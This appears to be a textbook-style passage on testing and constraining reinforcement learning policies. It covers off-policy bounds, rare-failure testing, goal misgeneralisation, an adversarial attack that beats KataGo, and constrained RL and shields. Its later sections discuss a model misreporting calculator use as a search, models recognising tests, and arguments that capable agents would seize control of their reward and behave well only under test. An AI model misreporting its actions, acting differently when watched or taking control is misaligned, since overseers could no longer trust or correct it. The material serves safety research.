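Subtracting a number fixed before treatment from each patient's outcome should not change the true difference between two policies. Both would treat the same patients, so their average outcomes would change by the same amount, as with a shaping reward that depends only on the starting state. If the estimated difference changes substantially, something other than treatment probably contributed to it. The likely cause is that sicker patients received different treatments and the evaluation confused the effect of their illness with the effect of the drugs.

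The one-year comparison supports this best, because the two rewards differed only in whether they removed prognosis. In the three-month comparison, the corrected reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which may explain part of the fall. In both comparisons, Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, which could also have affected the estimates.

The correction cannot remove the influence of factors missing from the registry. It may also remove some real benefit, because doctors choose treatments partly using the same measurements that predict the outcome. Rhee estimated this loss at no more than 27%. Restoring it would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still less than 3% of a clinically important difference.

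The result also does not show that the drugs are ineffective or that no policy could improve on the doctors. The 95% interval for the final estimate runs from −0.002 to +0.007, which is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. The p-values were calculated as if the 15 evaluations were independent, but the evaluations share many patients, so the original p-value of 0.0002 was probably too low. Most doctors in these hospitals already followed the guidelines, which left little to improve. With a method that did not use reinforcement learning, most of the apparent benefit also disappeared once prognosis was removed.

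### Acting on a lower bound

A team needs a rule for when an estimate is good enough to act on. One option is to calculate a value that the new policy very probably exceeds, and to proceed only if that value is higher than the value of current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced a method of this kind in 2015.

Rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply each by its importance weight. Rare, enormous weights would make any bound useless, so the method replaces every product above a limit κ with κ. Because the products are never negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With n records, the formula is

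lower bound = M − 7κ ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)] − √[2S² ln(2/δ) / n]

where M is the average of the capped products and S² is their variance. If the policy's true value is below some baseline, the probability that the bound is above that baseline is at most δ.

Suppose doctors achieve 0.70 and a new policy has M = 0.80, with S = 1.5, κ = 10 and δ = 0.05. With 1,000 records, the lower bound is 0.80 − 0.086 − 0.129 ≈ 0.59, so the team should keep the current practice. With 10,000 records and the same M and S, the lower bound is about 0.75, so the policy passes because the bound is above the doctors' 0.70.

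Rawat stresses that the limit κ must not depend on the records that produce the final bound, so the team should choose it with separate data. The team should also choose the policy with separate data. If a team runs independent tests on 20 policies that are no better than current practice, and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) used the bound as the objective when training a policy for buses that can leave their route to pick up passengers. They made many small changes to an existing policy, calculated the bound for each version, and trained a neural network to predict it from the policy's parameters. They then adjusted the policy to increase the predicted bound while keeping the policy close to the original.

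In simulation, the average number of passengers per hour in the worst 5% of cases rose from 57.1 to 63.5, compared with 62.0 for conservative Q-learning and 61.4 for implicit Q-learning. But the network only approximates the bound, and training will favour policies for which its prediction is too high. The guarantee holds only if the team recalculates the bound for the finished policy, using the actual formula and new records. A study of a real Chicago bus route also used a simulator.

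A high-confidence bound protects only against random error. If the state omits severity, as in the example of untreated patients, more records will raise the bound towards 89.5% and the team will become more confident in the wrong answer. The method also assumes that the team knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, which is realistic for a computer-controlled bus but not for a hospital.

### Checks in order

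The order matters because failing an early check makes the later results hard to interpret. A policy that passes every check is a candidate for a supervised trial, but may still be unsafe to use.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the people who made the decisions what they relied on, and check the timing of the records | A reason for treatment is missing from the state, or the state includes later information |
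| 2. Measure how much of the data supports the policy | The effective sample size is below about 10% of the records, or the matching cases are unusually short or mild |
| 3. Evaluate random actions, no treatment and current practice in the same way | A clearly bad policy scores as well as the new one, or the estimate for current practice differs from its recorded results |
| 4. Compare the estimate with the best possible outcome | The estimated value is higher than if every patient survived |
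| 5. Use at least two methods with different assumptions | They disagree about which policy is better, or differ by more than the claimed gain |
| 6. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | The gain shrinks sharply or disappears |
| 7. Calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be | A factor of plausible strength could explain the result |
| 8. Change the time step, discount factor and reward weights within reasonable limits | The gain appears only with the original settings |
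| 9. Calculate a lower bound for the final policy on unused records | The bound is below the value of current practice |

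## Testing a policy for rare and unfamiliar failures

Past records cannot show what happens when a new policy makes every decision, so someone has to run the policy, usually in a simulator first. But the failures that matter most may be rare, and a test of ordinary length will usually miss them.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

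(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the team needs about 47,000 runs. With two failures, it needs about 63,000.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out that current evaluations of AI systems readily show that a model can do something dangerous but rarely show that it can't. They treat the claim that a capability is absent as a statistical hypothesis, and test whether a rate is below a chosen threshold.

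A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, the policy must be nearly 30 times as safe as the standard requires. A team that expects a smaller margin should plan for more runs from the start, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% limit.

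The test runs must also reflect the conditions the policy will face in use. Suppose a delivery robot fails in 10% of snowstorms and meets a snowstorm on 1 trip in 100. Snowstorms will cause a failure on about 1 trip in 1,000, but a million clean runs in a simulator without snow would not reveal this. A thousand steps within one run do not count as a thousand independent runs. If the team changes the policy after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

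### Differences between training seeds

Training the same program twice on the same task can produce quite different policies. The random seed determines the network's starting values, the exploratory actions and the chance events in the simulator. Small early differences can grow because the policy's actions determine what it learns from next. For example, a kart that finds a shortcut early will practice it often, while another may never find it. Even offline methods varied by more than 20 points between seeds in Wanjari's robot tests.

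Teams often train many policies and keep the one with the best score, which makes the chosen policy look better than it is. Suppose 20 policies have true scores that average 80 with a standard deviation of 3, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 89.3. True differences between policies account for only 9/25 of the variance in measured scores, so the chosen policy's expected score on a new test is 80 + 0.36 × 9.3 ≈ 83.4, and random error added about 6 points to its first score.

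As in off-policy evaluation, the final test therefore needs new data. A team also learns little about the training method by testing one policy thoroughly. If it plans to retrain every week, it will use a different policy each week, so it needs to know how badly policies trained from the worst random seeds perform.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

A stress test changes the simulator's settings and measures when the policy stops working. In the workshop, the policy of always easing was worth 47.7 when easing wore out the machine in 10% of weeks. If that fraction is p, the policy's value is (7 − 18p)/(0.1 + 0.09p).

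| Chance of wear when easing | Value of always easing | Value of always pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.7 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| 40% | −1.5 | 6.9 |

The two policies are equal at about 34%. The manager therefore only needs to know whether the rate of wear could be that high, not the exact rate. In this way, a stress test can show how accurate a simulator needs to be.

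Real simulators have many settings, such as friction, sensor noise and delay. Changing one at a time can miss failures that occur only when two settings are unusual at once, but trying every combination becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With three levels per setting, five settings have 243 combinations and 20 settings have about 3.5 billion.

Adaptive search concentrates on the combinations most likely to cause trouble. The program measures how close each run came to failure, for example the smallest distance between a kart and the edge of the track, then changes the settings in whatever direction reduces that distance. The search can itself use reinforcement learning, by training an adversary that gets a reward when the policy fails. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe how researchers also use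 this idea in training, by looking for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over U of J(π, U)

Here U is whatever is uncertain, such as the transition probabilities or the sensor readings, and J is the expected return. The resulting policy protects only against the values of U that the designer allowed for. If that range is too wide, it may become so cautious that it does badly in ordinary conditions.

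Adaptive search finds examples of failure, but it doesn't measure how often they will happen in use. It may find that the policy fails in a hurricane that will never occur where the policy operates. If it finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may be weak, so it helps to plant a known fault and check that the search can find it.

#### Measuring a rare failure

To estimate a failure rate, the team can make rare conditions common in the test and then correct the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a drone meets a strong gust on 1 flight in 1,000 and crashes in 5% of gusts. The crash rate is 1 in 20,000 flights, so 10,000 ordinary flights have a 61% chance of including no crashes.

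If half of the 10,000 simulated flights have a gust, about 250 will crash. Gusts are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each of these crashes gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that figure.

This precision applies only to crashes caused by gusts. The other 5,000 flights were calm, and if none crashed, the crash rate in calm weather could still be as high as 3/5,000, which is 12 times the estimated rate from gusts. The estimate also depends on how common the team thinks gusts are. If gusts are twice as common, the crash rate from gusts is also twice the estimate. If the test changes the chance of a disturbance at every step of a long run, the weights become as uneven as they do in off-policy evaluation.

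Splitting avoids these weights by restarting the simulator from near misses. Suppose 1 run in 10 comes within three metres of an obstacle, 1 in 10 of those comes within two metres, 1 in 10 of those comes within one metre, and 1 in 10 of those hits it. The collision rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the team can estimate the rate to within about 20%, while 4,000 ordinary runs would probably include no collision. Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore states.

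### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses a sample of runs to calculate limits on how often a policy will break a safety rule and to find the states where its safety is uncertain.

The researchers first trained policies with PPO for 100,000 episodes on two simulated tasks, walking with a four-legged robot (Ant) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). They then recorded 1,000 runs and labelled each as safe or unsafe. A second network compressed each image of the state into a short list of numbers. The researchers used these numbers to fit a strict and a lenient barrier certificate, which are formulas that separate states considered safe from the rest. They treated states that only the lenient certificate accepted as uncertain, and trained the policy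 for another 100,000 episodes from starting points likely to lead to those states.

| Task | Limits on the violation rate before further training | After training on uncertain states | After the same amount of ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

Training on the uncertain states made the limits much narrower, but an upper limit of 15% is still far too high for most safety-critical uses. Nor could 1,000 runs support a claimed violation rate of 1 in 10,000, because even with no violations, the upper limit at the study's 99.9% confidence level would be 0.69%.

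The published limits may also be too low. With k violations in N runs, a barrier formula with d adjustable numbers and a permitted error probability of δ, Prashant and Easwaran calculate the limit as

[k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))] / N

If k = 0 and d = 1, the formula gives zero after any number of runs, which cannot be right. For the same values, the theorem it comes from gives 0.69% after 1,000 runs. With k = 100 and d = 11, the formula gives about 15% and the theorem about 21%, because the formula leaves out the theorem's allowance for choosing which violations to set aside.

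Even a correct limit assumes that every starting state is safe and that the sampled runs are representative of those in use. The second assumption is the more likely to fail in practice, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. A worn motor or a new type of floor is enough to violate it. The guarantee also covers only the written safety rule and the policy tested, so any later training invalidates it.

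### When the simulator differs from the world

Measuring a simulator's errors requires comparing its predictions with what later happens in use. OpenAI did this with its language models, which are policies that choose what to write next. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an unreleased model writes a new reply at some point in a real conversation between a user and an earlier model. Another model checks these replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the rate of misbehaviour after release.

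OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 with the rates in actual use. It also includes forecasts for earlier models, made after the fact. It reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

One forecast was much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

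Either the conversations had changed or the simulator did not reproduce the real system. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, with conversations from the period when that model was in use. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulator was the main cause. They suspect a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software in the real service. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

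The forecasts were most useful when the rate of a misbehaviour changed. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Across all 20 misbehaviours, it was closer in only 11 and was no better overall.

Before relying on a simulator, other teams can do the same check by running a policy that is already in service in the simulator and comparing the results with its real record. Each type of failure needs its own comparison, because the typical error here was only 1.5 but one error was 21.

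### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail when the simulator is accurate and the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so going right and going to the coin earned the same return. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

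Unlike reward hacking, this behaviour earned a low reward in the new levels. But no one could have detected the problem from training scores, because both goals led to the same score in training.

Langosco and colleagues then tested what the policy had learned by making the wall at the end of the level passable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The critic trained alongside the policy gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The same reward had therefore taught the policy to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, and neither was the intended goal.

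In another experiment, a policy learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted it to find lines or yellow objects, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

The wrong goals appeared consistently across training seeds, so ten policies trained from different seeds could agree and still share the same flaw.

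More varied training greatly reduced the failure, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in mazes with the target near the upper right corner, it kept relying on location until they placed the target across quite a large area. It is therefore hard to predict how much variety a policy needs.

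*CoinRun* (2023) reports that another remedy, an algorithm called ACE, produced a policy that pursued the coin. ACE continued to learn in the new levels without receiving rewards there, so it requires examples of the new situation, which a team may not have before deploying the policy.

Some of the dispute about these results is over the word "goal", since the CoinRun policy could just have a habit of moving right. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy has a goal if its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid world, this definition correctly separated a policy that went to the wrong place from one that had become incompetent, but the calculation is impractical for large problems. For testing, how the policy behaves matters more than whether it counts as having a goal. The team should list what always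 accompanies the reward in training, such as a location or a colour, and build tests that separate each of these from the reward.

### An opponent who finds the weak point

Random testing is especially misleading when someone can choose the situations a policy faces. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained to beat it. The opponent steered games towards positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudged.

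The opponent won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, the opponent still won 973 of 1,000 games. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness, because strong players seldom produce such positions.

KataGo's developer then trained the program on examples of the attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new version when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it searched. The 3/n rule puts KataGo's loss rate with search below 0.75%, but only against that opponent. After further training, the opponent learned to beat the new version too, by moving the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

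The developer kept adding new attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the May 2024 version and found another variant of the ring attack, with a larger, oblong group of stones. This attack won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training against known attacks made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

A policy that people may try to manipulate needs testing by an opponent that can adapt to each defence. If real attackers will face a fixed defence and can practise against a copy of it, the test opponent should be able to do the same. The effort needed to find a successful attack is then more informative than the failure rate against old attacks.

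### Agents that may be impossible to test safely

In all these cases, a failed test did no serious harm and the policy did not behave differently because it was a test. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that neither would hold for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are programs designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon is the main example. The argument has four premises:

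1. A capable enough agent that maximises reward over a long horizon has an incentive to prevent people from withholding the reward, which could mean taking control away from them.
2. A test shows whether the agent would do this only if the agent believes it has a real opportunity.
3. A real opportunity is too dangerous to give, and a capable enough agent will recognise a false one and behave well.
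4. No other method can yet show that such an agent is safe.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents above a certain capability level, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

#### Would the agent want control?

In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen set out the conditions behind the first premise. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and act rationally under uncertainty, including by gathering information when it is worth the effort. It must consider that interfering with its reward signal might bring high reward, and be able to test this with little effort. A successful takeover must also be possible. The agent would then have a reason to keep reducing the risk of outside interference, because that risk never reaches zero.

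One objection is that training on a reward does not necessarily produce a policy that pursues reward, as when the CoinRun policy ran past the coin. But an agent with some other long-term goal could also benefit from control, and its designers would not know what the goal was. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents could be harmless or even very beneficial, though he claims that nobody knows how to build them reliably.

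Another response is to shorten the horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and counts only rewards received before the door opens, so influencing the outside world later would not increase its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a related design that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it has no incentive to develop new capabilities that would help only after that. The argument does not apply to such agents, but they are less useful for long tasks, and Cohen acknowledges that the sealed room would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

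Cohen also said in 2024 that language models were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their ability from imitating human text. That point is less reassuring now that developers use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks of more than 100 turns.

#### Could a test be both safe and informative?

A developer could give an agent small opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to read a forbidden file, without giving it a chance to take over anything. These tests can reveal bad behaviour, but an agent that waits for a better opportunity would pass them. A developer could also test weaker agents and extrapolate to stronger ones, but Cohen argues that a method might work for years on agents that do not recognise tests and then fail on the first agent that does.

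False opportunities would solve the problem if agents could not tell them from real ones. OpenAI's replayed conversations provide some evidence that tests can be made this realistic for current models. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the records | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as tests |
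|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Six sets of traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise as tests because they looked like exam questions or included a request for a file with a telltale name. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of records from tests for scheming, compared with 0.12% in real use and 0.076% in replayed conversations.

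Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may need files and websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another model imitated the responses of the agents' tools. When that model had limited information, a judge mistook its records for real ones 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code and other help, the rate rose to 49.5%, which means the judge did about as well as it would have by guessing.

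These results weaken the claim that models will always recognise a test, but they don't refute Cohen and colleagues' argument, which concerns future agents that are better at recognising tests. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model an opportunity to take control, so its good behaviour in them is little evidence of what it would do if it had one. A developer could add such an opportunity, but changing the conversation might make the test recognisable again.

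The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in the drone example. That would help with known risks, but not with those that arise only when a model gets a new ability or tool.

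#### Ban, study or limit

The fourth premise may not remain true. Researchers might find a way to verify an agent's goals from its internal workings, or prove that a design is safe, in which case Cohen says regulators should relax the ban. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should both follow scientific evidence and help to produce it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to collect evidence faster. This is sensible for most risks, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, no one can safely collect the most relevant evidence about these agents.

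Any ban also needs a way to identify the agents it covers. Cohen and colleagues suggest identifying them by the resources used to train them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that agents increasingly gain their abilities from computation during use, such as searching through many possible plans, which a limit on training would not cover. Computation during use is also hard to limit, because agents can share it, store the results or learn from them.

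Osogami proposes a limit on how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. If sequences of up to T − 1 actions have proved very low risk in practice, regulators could allow sequences of T actions. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. This would slow the growth of autonomy, as Osogami intends.

The proposal works only if risk grows gradually with the number of actions. An agent could instead behave well for 99 actions because the hundredth is the first at which misbehaving would succeed, or it could wait until a certain date. A developer would also need about 3 million runs without a catastrophe to show that the risk of one is below one in a million for a given number of actions, and those runs would still have to resemble real use.

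Much depends on what counts as an action, since a single command can start a program that does thousands of things. Osogami does not settle this question or how to make sure that an agent stops at its limit. He also has no solution for separate agents that each stay within their limits but happen to produce a dangerous sequence of actions together.

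## Limiting what a policy can do

Testing measures how often a policy fails but does not prevent the failures. A team can also restrict the policy, either by changing the training objective or by adding a component that blocks dangerous actions.

### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose policy A earns 110 in 99% of episodes and loses 890 in the other 1%, while policy B always earns 95. A's mean return is 0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 890 = 100, so ordinary training selects A.

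Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. In 100 typical episodes of A, the worst five are one loss of 890 and four gains of 110, so A's CVaR at 5% is (−890 + 4 × 110)/5 = −90.

| Episodes included | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 95 |
| Worst 50% | 90 | 95 |
| Worst 5% | −90 | 95 |
| Worst 1% | −890 | 95 |

A program that maximises CVaR at 5%, the average outcome over the worst 5% of episodes, will choose B. The team has to decide on the percentage beforehand, because A scores higher whenever the average covers more than the worst two thirds of episodes.

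CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because most runs don't count towards it. In a test of 100 episodes, A has a 37% chance of never having its large loss, in which case its estimated CVaR is 110.

With CVaR, reward can still offset harm. If A earned about 341 in its good episodes instead of 110, its CVaR at 5% would be 95, the same as B's, even though it would still lose 890 once in 100 episodes. If the loss stands for an injury, the team may not want any amount of earnings to offset it.

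### Putting a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. Besides the reward, each step has a cost, such as 1 for a collision. In the notation of Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the limit. With a penalty in the reward, the designer has to guess how large a penalty will keep collisions rare enough. With a constraint, the designer sets the limit and training finds the penalty.

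The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which gives cost a price λ, called the multiplier, and repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy to increase J_r(π) − λJ_c(π).
2. Measure the cost and change λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η sets how fast λ moves.

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. In PPO, the program replaces each action's advantage with its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage.

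Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 per trip and causes 3 collisions per 100 trips, or a slow route, which earns 7 and causes 1. The limit is 2 collisions per 100 trips. The fast route scores 10 − 3λ and the slow route 7 − λ, so the fast route is better until λ passes 1.5. With η = 0.4, λ starts at 0 and rises to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The policy then switches to the slow route, which is under the limit, so λ falls back to 1.2. The policy returns to the fast route and keeps alternating between the two from then on.

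The best policy here takes each route half the time, which earns 8.5 and causes exactly 2 collisions per 100 trips. The alternating policies match this on average, but the one the team saves may be the fast one, which breaks the limit. The team therefore needs to measure the collision rate of the saved policy, not the average rate late in training.

Real training oscillates for a similar reason. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier responds late, so the penalty is first too small and then too large, and the policy swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious. The paper adds a second penalty that responds to violations at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes another remedy, by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost,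 while theirs also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though all its tests were in simulation.

### What a limit on the average allows

A limit of one violation per episode on average allows 100 violations in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. This may be acceptable if each violation is a minor scrape, but not if 100 violations in one episode mean a destroyed robot. The team could instead limit the average number of violations in the worst 1% of episodes (the CVaR at 1%), which would be 100 here, or limit the share of episodes with any violation.

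Discounting can weaken the limit further, because a policy can cause many late collisions that hardly count towards it.

Training may also fail to meet the limit. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk or run with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. One method they used, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), makes small updates that are each meant to stay within the limit. It succeeded on HalfCheetah, a simple two-legged runner. On the Go1, a four-legged robot, training ended with a fall in nearly every episode (0.96 per episode). The Go1 also fell about 37,000 times during training with CPO, compared with 17,000 with PPO and no limit.

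### Staying safe while learning

The Lagrangian method learns which actions are unsafe by taking them during training. Vignola and colleagues point out that standard algorithms for constrained problems guarantee safety only after training has converged.

Safety throughout training requires prior knowledge, because without it no one can know that the first action is safe. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model of the system with a known bound on its error, and at least one starting policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Their program draws a set of models that fit the data so far and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within the allowed limit under all of them. As data accumulate, the models differ less and the program can accept less cautious policies. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues,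 2017) uses a related idea, in which the region of states where the policy may safely operate grows as the model improves.

The guarantee requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. Suppose a random model has a 10% chance of being close enough in one dimension of the state. If the system has only one dimension, 29 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is close. If it has six independent dimensions, the chance per sample is one in a million, and the program needs about 3 million samples. In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples produced safe policies, including on real hardware, but with so few samples the evidence for safety comes from the experiments, not the proof. The proof also covers only expected cost, so it does not rule out the rare bad episodes described above.

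### Shields

A shield checks every action before the system carries it out, so it can rule out individual events instead of limiting how often they happen on average. A classical shield combines a model of the environment with a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one such rule in the Atari game Seaquest: after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps. To obey this rule, the system must know how long the diver has been on board, which a single screen does not show. In small problems, the program converts such a rule into a counter and adds it to the state. In Seaquest, the counter only detects violations, and a neural network keeps track of the history by summarising past screens.

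To build the shield, the program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The finished shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose a robot sets its speed once a second and can change it by at most 1 metre per second each time. It is moving at 2 metres per second towards a ledge 5 metres away. If it speeds up to 3 metres per second, it will be 2 metres from the ledge a second later. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it will travel another 3 metres (2 in the first second and 1 in the next) and go over the edge. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration while the robot is still 5 metres away. It allows the robot to stay at 2 metres per second, because after a second the robot will have 3 metres left and need only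 1 to stop.

If the model is right and the starting state is unmarked, the rule holds however bad the policy is, even on the first day of training. But if the floor is icy and the model is based on normal braking, the shield will allow the action that sends the robot over the edge. The model only has to describe what matters for the rule. Designers usually make it pessimistic, which means the shield also blocks actions that would have been harmless. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists building a correct and useful model, and handling large problems, as open challenges.

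#### Shielding with an unknown model

RECREG allows a small risk and can work without a known model. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid breaking the rule. At each step, the shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy. If that probability is too high, the backup policy acts instead. The permitted risks for all steps add up to the limit for the episode, so a 5% limit spread evenly over 400 steps allows 0.0125% per step.

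The strength of the guarantee depends on what the program is given:

- With known transition probabilities, the limit holds from the start of training, provided that the backup policy meets it from every starting state.
- If the program estimates the probabilities by counting, the limit holds with high probability once every action has been tried often enough in every state.
- If the program learns the risk directly, without a model, the limit holds only once learning has converged.

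All three versions also assume that a dangerous action reveals itself within a fixed number of steps.

Trying every action in every state often enough can be infeasible. The required number of visits grows with (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps to look ahead and ε is the permitted estimation error, which must be below the risk allowed per step. One of the test problems has 400 states, 400 steps, a 5% risk limit and H = 4. If the risk is spread evenly over the steps, each action in each state, including the dangerous ones, needs about 400 billion visits, before constant and logarithmic factors.

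A small version of Pacman shows how much a known model helps. The player earns a reward of 1 for collecting the food and must avoid a ghost in at least 99% of episodes.

| Method | Transition probabilities known? | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | Yes | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| ProbShield, an earlier shield | Yes | 0.966 | 99.3% |
| RECREG, estimated model | No | 0.063 | 98.4% |
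| RECREG, no model | No | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| CPO | No | 0.485 | 97.3% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | No | 0.978 | 89.1% |
| Q-learning with no safety method | No | 0.989 | 39.6% |

No method without the true probabilities reached 99%. RECREG with an estimated model came closest but hardly ever collected the food, and the version without a model did about as well as the Lagrangian method. RECREG met its targets more reliably on smaller problems.

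For harder tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network as the model. In a simulated driving task, the shield reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, but the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. In two more difficult versions, it cut violations by about 90% or more but lost more than half of the return. An older shield, AMBS, performed about the same. In Seaquest, however, the shielded policies scored at least as well as the unrestricted one, perhaps because bringing divers to the surface promptly is also a good strategy.

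Shields also take computing time. In Pacman, the program ran at about 2,600 steps per second with the exact shield, 250 when it recalculated risks from its estimated model, and 27 when it estimated risks from 10,000 simulated runs per decision.

### Control barrier functions

Robots that move continuously often use a control barrier function, written h. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The condition is that h may fall only at a rate proportional to its current value, so the system must slow its approach as it nears the boundary:

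dh/dt ≥ −αh

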